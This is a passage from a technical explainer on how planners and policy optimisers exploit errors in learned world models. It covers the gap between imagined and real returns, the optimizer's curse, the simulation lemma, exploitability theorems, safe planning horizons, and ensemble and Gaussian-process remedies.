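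They don't describe the resulting motions. The robot also judges its success from images, so a bad plan may come from a wrong score rather than a wrong prediction. In their experience, planning works well when the training data cover a broad range of states and actions. That fits with Schneider's crashes, where the data covered very little.

### Comparing the two returns

To detect the failure, a researcher can run the same policy from the same starting states in the model and in the real environment, then compare the average returns. If πₖ is the policy after k updates, the return gap is:

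$$\Delta_k = \hat{J}(\pi_k) - J(\pi_k)$$

Measuring the gap between the imagined return Ĵ and the real return J repeatedly during training helps show how much of it arose during optimisation. Suppose a policy starts with an imagined return of 50 and a real return of 40, and ends with 90 and 30. The gap was 10 at the start and grew by 50 during optimisation, but the final gap of 60 doesn't separate the two amounts. Plotting both returns also shows whether the policy got worse in reality. Final returns of 130 and 70 would give the same gap of 60, even though the real return had risen from 40 to 70.

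Mishra and colleagues use the gap to test for exploitation, reasoning that a planner relying on unrealistic behaviour will produce a large one. However, a large gap does not prove exploitation, because compounding error can also produce one. Watching the imagined runs may reveal the cause, as it did with the untouched cylinder, but in a task like Swimmer, a small error in predicted speed at every step might look natural.

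A small average gap can mislead too. If the model overrates a policy by 40 points from half of the starting positions and underrates it by 40 from the other half, the average gap is zero. Comparing returns at each starting position would reveal the problem. As with the Acrobot comparison, even a perfect match at every position would not reveal any better policies that the optimiser discarded.

The test also needs real runs, which the learned model was supposed to reduce the need for. Kurutach and colleagues tried checking the policy inside the model from new starting states, but found this insufficient because the model tends to repeat its errors.

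They also tried using the real return to decide when to stop training the policy in each round. This was possible because their "real" environment was the MuJoCo simulator, where extra runs are easy to do. Surprisingly, this was not the best rule. It stopped training too early, which left the policy little room to explore, so the dynamics model remained poor.

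## Why does optimisation find the model's mistakes?

An optimiser only compares the predicted scores of plans and keeps the highest. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, so this comparison is enough to lead the optimiser to the model's errors, even though it has no information about where they are.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose a model scores N plans that are all really worth 0. Each score has an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model has no bias, since it overrates plans as often as it underrates them. But the plan with the highest score is usually an overrated one, and the average overestimate grows with N:

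| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which people rank options by estimated value and choose the top one.

By itself, the curse causes disappointment but no harm. If all the plans are worth the same, the optimiser loses nothing by picking the wrong one. If their values differ, picking the highest score is still better than picking at random. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and the same kind of error as above:

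| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment is greatest when the choice matters least.

### Ten bad estimates among a thousand

The harm comes when the model is much less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 plans are familiar (they resemble behaviour in the data). Their true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar. Most untried ways of moving a robot are bad, so the true values of these ten average −2, also with a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 5.

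A plan's predicted value is its true value plus the error, so the two variances add. The familiar plans' predicted values have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005. The highest of 990 draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best familiar plan has a predicted value of about 3.25. The unfamiliar plans' predicted values have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unfamiliar plan has a predicted value of −2 + 1.54 × 5.1, or about 5.85.

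On average, the fraction of a plan's predicted lead over its group's mean that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the predicted ones. For familiar plans that fraction is 1/1.01, or 99%, so the best-looking one is worth about 3.2. For unfamiliar plans it is 1/26, or about 4%. The best-looking unfamiliar plan leads its group's mean by 7.85, but only 0.3 of that is real, so it is worth about −1.7.

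| | Best-looking familiar plan | Best-looking unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 3.25 | 5.85 |
| True value | 3.2 | −1.7 |

If we drew many such sets of plans, the optimiser would choose an unfamiliar plan about four times in five. The plan it chose would be worth −0.7 on average, which is worse than picking one of the 1,000 at random. Without the ten unfamiliar plans, its choice would be worth 3.2 on average.

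Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy for the curse, which here means shrinking each estimate towards its group's average, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. That would fix this example, since the two leading plans would then have estimates of 3.2 and −1.7. But it requires knowing how large the errors are for each kind of plan, which a model trained only to predict the next state doesn't provide.

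### Old data, new behaviour

Learned simulators tend to have this uneven pattern of errors because of *distribution shift*. If e(s, a) is the size of the model's error for action a in state s, then the error that training reduces and the error that matters to the new policy are two different averages:

$$E_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{old}}}[e(s,a)], \qquad E_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{new}}}[e(s,a)]$$

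Here d_old is how often each state and action occurs in the data, and d_new is how often each occurs under the new policy. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that both the states and the actions shift. Taking a new action in a familiar state is already risky, and it may lead to a state that is not in the data.

Some shift is unavoidable, because a policy has to behave differently from the old one to do better. The model therefore has to be accurate about behaviour that is better than most of the behaviour in its training data.

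In the maze, the model's average error on its log is zero, but when the policy always presses right, one in three of its imagined moves is the false move through the wall. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes the same point about a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

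In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a model of a simulated chemical reactor on data from conventional controllers, then used it to plan valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they ran it in the simulated plant, the results were far from the model's predictions and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

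### Why a good validation score is not enough

Regularisation, such as penalising large weights, and testing on held-out data are the standard remedies for overfitting, but Kurutach and colleagues consider them insufficient. Both help a model generalise to new examples from the same distribution as its training data, whereas policy optimisation steers towards places where data is scarce.

Regularisation can even make the harmful error more likely. It pushes a model towards simpler functions, and in the maze the simplest rule is that pressing right always moves the agent right, even through the wall.

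Held-out data can also share a fault with the training data. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) traced one such case in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of future images. In the recordings for a navigation task called Wall, each unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model had a normal validation loss, but it had learned both rates and therefore underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, so the planner chose actions that were too large.

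Repairing a technical fault in another model cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. After the repair, the planner lost 10% of the problems it had solved at some point in its search, compared with 7% before. That difference is only a handful of problems and may be due to chance, but the much better validation score clearly did not make the planner more reliable.

### Searching for longer

Tian and colleagues measured the effect of extra optimisation in Wall, an environment where the agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the other room. Their planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. After every round, they carried out the current plan in the real environment without replanning.

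After 11 rounds of refinement, the plan solved 56% of 148 problems. After 30 rounds it solved 39%, although its predicted cost had kept falling, and after 60 rounds it solved 28%. Sampling three times as many sequences per round made no significant difference, so on this task the drop in success came from repeated refinement.

They also ran 50 candidate plans from a single round to see how much of the difference in their predicted costs was real. At round 10, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their real costs. By round 20, only 44% did. This is probably because the early rounds discard the bad plans. The remaining plans are about equally good, so most of the difference in their predicted costs comes from the model's error.

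Keeping every action within the range of the training data helped only partly. On the Wall task, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 37%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%. The plans that still failed combined familiar actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

Longer searches don't always do harm. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. As the search got longer, seven combinations stopped solving between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier. The other six stopped solving at most 8%, and two of those still solved all of them.

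### Flexible models, many joints and long rollouts

Flexible models make exploitation worse because they can be wrong in more ways. A straight line fitted to a thousand measurements has only two parameters, and if they are wrong, the poor fit is usually easy to see. A deep network can fit every measurement and still make very wrong predictions just outside the data.

The number of things the agent controls also matters. Boney and colleagues found no exploitation on Cartpole, where the only command is a push on the cart, but clear exploitation on Half-cheetah, a running robot with six joints. If each command had ten possible settings, Cartpole would have ten possible actions and Half-cheetah would have a million, so a similar amount of data would cover much less of Half-cheetah. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

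Long rollouts add compounding error. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds 0.01. The total is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. With a multiplier of 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1. Error growth therefore depends on the system as well as the model. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a set of tests for world models, found exponential error growth in one model that was quite accurate over short periods, and much less growth in three others. On a task with a spinning object, the errors shrank, probably because the object came to rest.

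An optimiser can choose actions that make the model's compounding error favourable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews ways of limiting this error and concludes that none eliminates it.

### Following the model's gradients

Many small errors can add up if an optimiser shifts every part of a plan in the direction that raises the predicted return. A plan of 50 steps for a robot with six joints contains 300 numbers. Suppose that moving any of them by 0.1 in the right direction adds 0.01 to the predicted return and nothing to the real one. The model's gradient gives the right direction for all 300 at once, so following it adds 3 to the predicted return. Random changes mostly cancel out, and even the best of 300 random attempts would add only about 0.5. A sampling planner can still achieve a similar gain by refining its samples over many rounds, which is consistent with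 what happened on Wall.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with the cross-entropy method on a maze task using DINO-WM. Gradient descent made the predicted distance to the goal small but failed to reduce the real distance. With the cross-entropy method, the two distances stayed almost equal. Tian and colleagues, using the same model, found that the cross-entropy method lost no solved problems on the maze task but lost half of them on Wall, so it is not safe in general.

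On Half-cheetah, Boney and colleagues found that gradient-based planning failed completely, driving the simulator into unstable states, while the cross-entropy method scored about 10,955. When they added a penalty for plans unlike past experience, the gradient-based planner scored 12,796 and the cross-entropy method 12,967. Gradient-based planning therefore worked as long as something kept the planner close to past experience.

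Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradients cause trouble either because gradient descent moves easily into states outside the training data or because the gradients themselves are poor, since nothing in training checks them. To address the first problem, they ran the planner's action sequences in the true simulator and trained the model on the results, but this did not improve gradient-based planning. Planning did improve when they trained the model on slightly altered inputs, chosen to make its errors as large as possible. This training also made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions. These results favour the second explanation, at least on their tasks.

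Gradients also tend to vanish or explode over long runs, which is a separate problem. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that gradient sizes vary widely in a method that works back through a model one step at a time, but are steadier when the model predicts several steps at once.

Some methods use gradients successfully. *SuperMimic* (2026) trains a humanoid robot's controller with gradients through 32 imagined steps. It trains the model on the model's own multi-step predictions, so that the model learns to correct its mistakes, and reports that the model stays stable over very long rollouts. But Kurutach and colleagues tried a multi-step loss in 2018 and found no significant benefit. The small gap between predicted and real returns in *Dream-MPC* also came from a gradient-based planner, which has a short horizon and replans at every step.

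### How far the comparison with adversarial examples goes

Boney and colleagues describe planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". To illustrate the parallel, Tian and colleagues optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. In planning, the actions correspond to the image, the goal to the label, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score.

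The parallel helps explain why a model's predictions can't reliably identify bad plans made with that model. The planner has already optimised the plan so that its predicted outcome looks successful. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

Attackers who alter a photograph usually keep the change too small for people to notice, but a planner normally has no such limit. It can move as far from the data as it likes if doing so raises the predicted score.

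A plan also contains more information than a single image. It includes both actions and predicted states, which should agree, so one can be checked against the other. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the combined action linking each pair of consecutive predicted states, then penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

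The largest difference from image classification is that carrying out a plan reveals whether it works. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall, the error is exposed as soon as the robot tries, whereas a classifier's mistake goes undetected until someone labels the image.

### Which errors survive new data

Exploitation tends to correct itself if the system adds that answer to its data. In the example of the thousand plans, suppose the agent tries the best-looking plan, learns its true value and then chooses again. On average, 1.5 of the ten unfamiliar plans look better than the best familiar one, so the agent makes one or two bad choices before it settles on the familiar plan worth 3.2.

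When the model underrates a plan, the error can last forever. Suppose one unfamiliar plan is worth 6, but the model predicts 2. The agent tries the familiar plan instead, finds it as good as predicted, and keeps choosing it. The same happens in the version of the maze with a false wall in the bottom row and a small prize in the corner. After 1,000 runs, the log contains 2,000 moves towards the corner and none that test the false wall, and the policy's imagined and real returns match exactly.

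New data also does not always correct the optimistic errors as fast as optimisation finds them. The Swimmer policy got worse within each round of training, even though its real experience was used to train the model at the start of the next. A large space of behaviour may contain many plans that the model overrates, and correcting one can lead the optimiser to another. The new data must also be accurate. On Wall, further training with the original position labels left success at 42%, compared with 84% on the same 50 problems with corrected labels.

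Optimistic errors also persist when the dataset is fixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that overestimates in learned value estimates build up in this setting, whereas an online learner could correct them by collecting data. An agent that can collect data still needs a reason to try plans that its model rates poorly.

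## Can exploitation be ruled out in principle?

More data makes a model more accurate but never perfect. If its errors are small everywhere, the return it predicts for each policy is close to the real return. But almost any error, however small, makes the model rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

### The simulation lemma

The guarantee about returns is known as the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and relies on its model of a state only after trying every action there often enough. They used the lemma to calculate how many visits to each state are enough. In their proof, that number grows with the fourth power of the number of states and, for discounted rewards, the eighth power of the horizon.

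Later versions measure the model's error by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a robot's step succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 85%, the distance is 0.05. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Suppose also that the model has the correct rewards, that they lie between 0 and 1 per step, and that h is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Then for every policy π:

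$$|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)| \le \gamma\, \delta\, h^2$$

The proof compares the real environment and the model one step at a time. At each step, the model assigns at most δ of the probability to the wrong states. The return from any state lies between 0 and h, because a reward of 1 on every step gives a discounted total of h. One step's misprediction therefore changes the expected return by at most δh, or γδh after discounting. This error can occur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is also h, so the total error is at most γδh². The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon increases both the possible effect of each error and the number of errors that can occur.

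Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, writes the lemma as an exact identity:

$$Q^{\pi} - \hat{Q}^{\pi} = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat{P}^{\pi})^{-1}(P - \hat{P})\,V^{\pi}$$

Here Q is the return after a given first action in a given state, V is the return from each state, and P and P̂ are the real and predicted transition probabilities. The term (P − P̂)V is the one-step error, and the inverse matrix adds up those errors along the policy's imagined rollouts. Favourable and unfavourable errors can cancel in the identity, but the bound assumes they never do.

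The bound is also too pessimistic over long horizons, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out. It lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability on every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much probability is still in the right place, which after t steps is at least (1 − δ) to the power t. With correct rewards, their bound becomes:

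$$|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)| \le B = \frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}$$

For a model with δ = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The error grows roughly with the square of the horizon at first, then levels off because it can't exceed the largest possible return.

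No bound that uses only δ and h can be lower. Lobel and Parr show this with an environment that gives a reward of 1 on every step and a model that predicts a small chance δ per step of getting stuck in a state with no reward. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the real return is 100 and the imagined return is about 50. Dann and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from changing what the model is trained to do.

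The actual error is usually much smaller than the worst case. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the lemma for deterministic systems with continuous states and checks it on 525 simulated combinations of environment, policy and model. The bound held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual error.

The lemma also limits the loss from exploitation. If the model's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most B, the estimate can be up to B too low for the best policy and up to B too high for the chosen one. The chosen policy's real return is then at most 2B below the best available. In the first row of the table, that is a loss of at most 1.65 out of a possible 10.

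### Why some rankings are almost always reversed

Two policies whose returns differ by less than 2B may still come out in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when a model can avoid such reversals altogether. Its formal definition fixes the rewards and a set of policies, then compares two transition models, T and T′, such as the real environment and its learned copy. They are *exploitable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which:

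$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which model is the real one. Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, as with the slow lift in the maze, which shrank every return by the same factor.

The main theorem is that every pair of models is exploitable on any policy set containing an open subset, unless the two models are equivalent or one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. Policies here can choose actions at random, for example pressing right 70% of the time. A policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and all sufficiently small adjustments to that policy's probabilities.

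The theorem shows that no model on these policy sets is imperfect but safe to optimise. Such a model could be coarse, rating two policies as equal when one is slightly better, but it would never put any pair in the wrong order. Ruling it out is a stronger result than showing that non-equivalent models must differ somewhere, which is true by definition.

The proof uses the gradient of each return function, which gives the change in the policy's probabilities that raises that return fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, x and y. Raising x by 0.001 adds 0.01 to both the real and the imagined return. Raising y by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the imagined return and leaves the real return unchanged. The two gradients are only about six degrees apart. Yet if we raise x by 0.001 and lower y by 0.02, the real return rises by 0.01 and the imagined return falls by 0.01. The two returns therefore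 rank the old and new policies in opposite orders.

The same trick works wherever the gradients point in different directions, so a reversal can be avoided only if they point in the same direction throughout the open subset. A return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so if the gradients point in the same direction throughout a small region, they do so everywhere. Moving among policies with the same real return then leaves the imagined return unchanged too. Each real return therefore corresponds to exactly one imagined return, and higher real returns correspond to higher imagined returns, so the models are equivalent.

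### What the theorem leaves open

The definition counts reversals that are too small to matter. The one above involves differences of 0.01, but the definition treats it the same as a reversal that sends a robot off a cliff.

The optimiser also need not reach a reversal. In the example, it would follow the model's gradient, raising x a lot and y a little, which also improves the real return. A small enough step along the model's gradient improves the real return as long as the model's gradient and the real one are less than 90 degrees apart. The Swimmer policy must have gone past the point where this holds, since its real return fell while its imagined return rose.

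The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes most robots. It also assumes that a policy can set its probabilities in each state independently. A neural network with ten thousand weights can't do this in a game with millions of states, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset. Part of the proof still applies. If the two gradients with respect to the weights point in different directions, a small change to the weights produces a reversal. But aligned gradients no longer prove that the models are equivalent.

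Restricting the policies severely enough can prevent reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with three states, in which each policy has a single adjustable probability that is the same in every state. The model mixes the real transition probabilities with 30% randomness, giving an error δ of 0.14, and still ranks all the policies correctly.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, the ones whose ranking we care about, because the set of near-optimal policies also contains an open subset. If near-optimal means within 1 of the best return, a policy within 0.5 of the best return stays near-optimal after any sufficiently small change. The same is true of near-deterministic policies. If a policy must choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state, a policy that does so 99.5% of the time can change slightly in any direction and still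 meet this requirement.

The theorem does not cover fully deterministic policies, because there are only finitely many of them (4⁹, or 262,144, in the maze). The paper finds no general condition guaranteeing that a finite set of policies has a safe but imperfect model, and presents this as bad news. In its counterexample, however, no error in the dynamics could lead to exploitation. The example has three policies in a two-state task, which choose the rewarded action in both states, in one state, or in neither, and every possible transition model ranks them in that order.

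The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's real return and its return in the model by B. In a finite set of policies, the model therefore can't reverse the ranking of any pair if all unequal real returns differ by more than 2B. With hundreds of thousands of policies, though, some unequal returns are likely to be closer than that.

### A safe planning horizon

Since small reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper also defines a version of exploitability that ignores them. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if some policy is better than another by more than ε in one model and worse by more than ε in the other. In the real maze, the route around the wall is better by 0.53, but in the model, the route through the wall is better by 0.28, so the two are ε-exploitable for any ε below 0.28.

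The simulation lemma rules out large reversals. A reversal with both margins above ε requires the model's errors about the two policies to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this is impossible if B is no greater than ε. Solving for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds:

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

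With ε = 1, the most reward the agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. The common discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100, so an agent using it needs a model that misplaces at most about one part in ten thousand of the probability for any state and action.

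The paper also gives a simpler rule of thumb, √(ε/δ), which is always on the cautious side:

| Model error δ | Tolerance ε | Safe horizon | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 101 | 100 |

The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a good state. One action always keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance of sending it to a state with no reward. If the model swaps the two actions, then at a horizon of 11 the safe action in each world is worth 11 and the other is worth 10. The reversal is exactly 1, and it grows with the horizon.

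In the paper's three-state examples, with a horizon of 10, the reversals were smaller than the bound. One model had an error of δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor predictor of how badly it misranks policies.

A fixed tolerance also becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the largest possible return does too. A tolerance of ε = 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11 and 1% at a horizon of 101. If a designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the same two models have safe horizons of about 12 and 1,112.

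The guarantee can also hold without changing what the agent does. In the maze, the model is completely wrong about one transition, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε. Setting ε = 1 gives a horizon of 2, or γ = 0.5. At that discount, the route through the wall is worth 0.25 in the model and the route around it is worth 0.016, so the agent still walks into the wall. The guarantee holds only because heavy discounting makes the real route worth almost nothing.

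### Measuring the worst error

To use the formula, an engineer has to know δ, the largest error over all states and actions, including those nobody has tried. A validation set can miss that error completely, as it would with the wall in the maze.

Measuring δ directly means trying every action in every state many times. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a number of tries that is sufficient in a finite environment. By its formula, certifying an error of at most 0.01 in the maze with 95% confidence takes about 75,000 tries of each action in each cell, or 2.7 million moves in total. Certifying an error of at most 0.0001 takes 27 billion moves. Someone who knew that the maze involves no chance could try each action in each cell just once. Most real tasks have far too many states for direct measurement to be possible.

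In continuous environments, δ can be uninformative. If the environment is deterministic, a model that predicts a robot's position one millimetre off puts all its probability on a state that doesn't occur, so δ is 1. Timor and colleagues use the size of the error instead, but their bound requires that small differences between states don't grow too quickly. With γ = 0.99, the difference between two nearby states can grow by at most about 1% per step, which excludes many unstable systems. Their bound also depends on the largest error over all states and actions.

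### Planning less far ahead when data is scarce

A shorter planning horizon can help even when the agent's real goal is long-term. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated the discount factor used for planning from the one used to judge the result. If h is the planning horizon, h* the longer horizon that defines the task, and n the number of samples for each state and action, then with probability at least 1 − p the loss from planning in the learned model is at most:

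$$(h^* - h) + 2h^2 \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \log \frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_h|}{p}}$$

This version assumes that the rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it again includes the square of the horizon.

|Π_h| is the number of policies that could be optimal at planning horizon h under *some* set of transition probabilities. An agent that cares only about the next reward ignores where its action leads, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. At long horizons, almost any policy can be. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because a longer horizon gives the planner more policies with which to fit the accidents of a small dataset.

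They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and a real discount factor of 0.99. They fitted the learned models to between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour. The best planning discount was below 0.65 on average, which gives an effective horizon of under three steps. It rose with the amount of data. Choosing the discount by cross-validation, which tests each policy in a model fitted to held-out data, came close to the best fixed setting at every dataset size. But these environments may favour short planning, because each action can lead to any of five states, so the effects of a choice probably fade quickly.

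*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a planner that uses a neural world model and replans at every step. On four control tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the default of 6. Compounding error could explain the drop, but so could the difficulty of searching over longer plans with the same number of samples.

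A shorter planning horizon doesn't remove false shortcuts. In the maze, the agent prefers the route through the wall at any discount factor above zero, and shortening the horizon only makes the longer real route look worse.

### Accuracy only where it affects value

The results above treat all prediction errors alike, but many have no effect on the agent's reward. A driving simulator that gets the shape of every cloud wrong has a δ of 1, yet it may predict the return of every policy perfectly. Zhu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that an arbitrarily small error can reverse a choice between two actions of nearly equal value.

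Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a standard under which irrelevant errors don't count. It uses the *Bellman update*, which revises the estimated value of a state to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that follow. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it produces the same updates, even if it predicts different next states. Grimm argues that a model of limited size should use its capacity to match these updates, and that the idea helps explain the success of MuZero, a system that learned to play board games and Atari games by planning in a learned model.

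A value-equivalent model produces the same Bellman updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions. If those functions include the true value function of a chosen policy, the model gives that policy exactly the right return, so it ranks all such policies correctly. But the guarantee covers only the chosen policies, and an optimiser may move to others. The model also has to learn the updates from data, so it can still assign the wrong value to an untried action.

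Zhu and colleagues seek a narrower guarantee, which covers only the particular change the agent wants to make. Their method compares a proposed policy with a known reference policy and accepts it only if its predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the error in that comparison. Otherwise the agent keeps the reference policy and collects more evidence. In tests where the language model Llama-3.1-8B had to choose and call software tools, always following the world model cut average success from 63% to 51%, while following it only when the proposed change passed this check raised success to 92%.

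## How well do ensembles of models protect against it?

A single trained network gives no sign of when its predictions are unreliable, but an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task, gives a rough one through disagreement among its predictions. Each network, or *member*, starts from different random weights and may also be trained on a different sample of the data. Training pulls the members towards the same prediction where data is plentiful, but where data is scarce, each prediction depends on random differences in training, so the members tend to disagree.

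The maze log has no examples of the agent pushing against the upper wall cell. If five networks learn from that log, two might predict open floor there and three might predict that the agent stays put. The route through the wall then works in two models and fails in three, while the route round the bottom works in all five. Training a policy to do well across the whole ensemble therefore favours the bottom route.

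If each network had an independent 30% chance of making this mistake, all five would make it together in only about 1 in 400 cases. An ensemble's protection depends largely on how independent its members' mistakes are.

### Randomness and lack of data

An outcome can be uncertain because the environment is random or because the model was trained on too little data from it. Suppose five networks each predict how far a push will move a cart across an uneven floor and how much that distance will vary across repeated pushes.

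| | Predicted distances (cm) | Variation each member predicts (standard deviation, cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar push | 9.9, 10, 10, 10, 10.1 | 2 |
| Untried push | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | 2 |

For the familiar push, the members agree that the cart will move about 10 cm, give or take 2 cm. That is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the floor, and a thousand more pushes would not reduce it. For the untried push, the members also disagree about the average distance. That is *epistemic* uncertainty, and a few real pushes would remove most of it. The total variance is the sum of the two:

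$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here μₖ and σₖ are the k-th member's predicted distance and standard deviation, and μ̄ is the average of the K predicted distances. The aleatoric part is 4 for both pushes. The epistemic part is almost zero for the familiar push and 18 for the untried one.

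Only the epistemic part of the variance indicates a risk of exploitation. An agent that avoided all variance would also reject the familiar push, even though the model describes it correctly.

### Averaging over every plausible model

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) argues that a method will suffer from model bias unless it considers the complete set of plausible dynamics. PILCO, the 2011 method that learned to swing up a real pendulum, comes close to doing so. It uses a *Gaussian process*, which computes a probability distribution over all the smooth functions that could have produced the data. Its predictions rely on a measure of similarity between two inputs x and x′, each combining a state and an action. With a single input variable, the similarity is proportional to:

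$$k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2 / 2\ell^2}$$

The length scale ℓ, which the method fits to the data, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two inputs one length scale apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at three length scales it is 0.01. A measurement therefore strongly affects predictions for nearby inputs but has almost no effect on those for distant inputs, where the predicted variance is large.

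PILCO starts an imagined run from a normal distribution over possible states and uses the Gaussian process to predict the distribution at the next step. It approximates that prediction with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, and repeats this until the run ends. It then computes the expected cost and adjusts the policy to reduce it.

In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) tested PILCO on a simulated pendulum task with and without its model's uncertainty. With the uncertainty, the average success rate was 94.52%. When they used only the Gaussian process's average prediction, it was 0%.

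The difference is dramatic, but it is weak evidence about exploitation, which requires a model that predicts false rewards. Without the uncertainty, the imagined runs went to arbitrary places far from the target, and small changes to the policy made no difference to the predicted cost. Learning failed because the optimiser had no gradient to follow.

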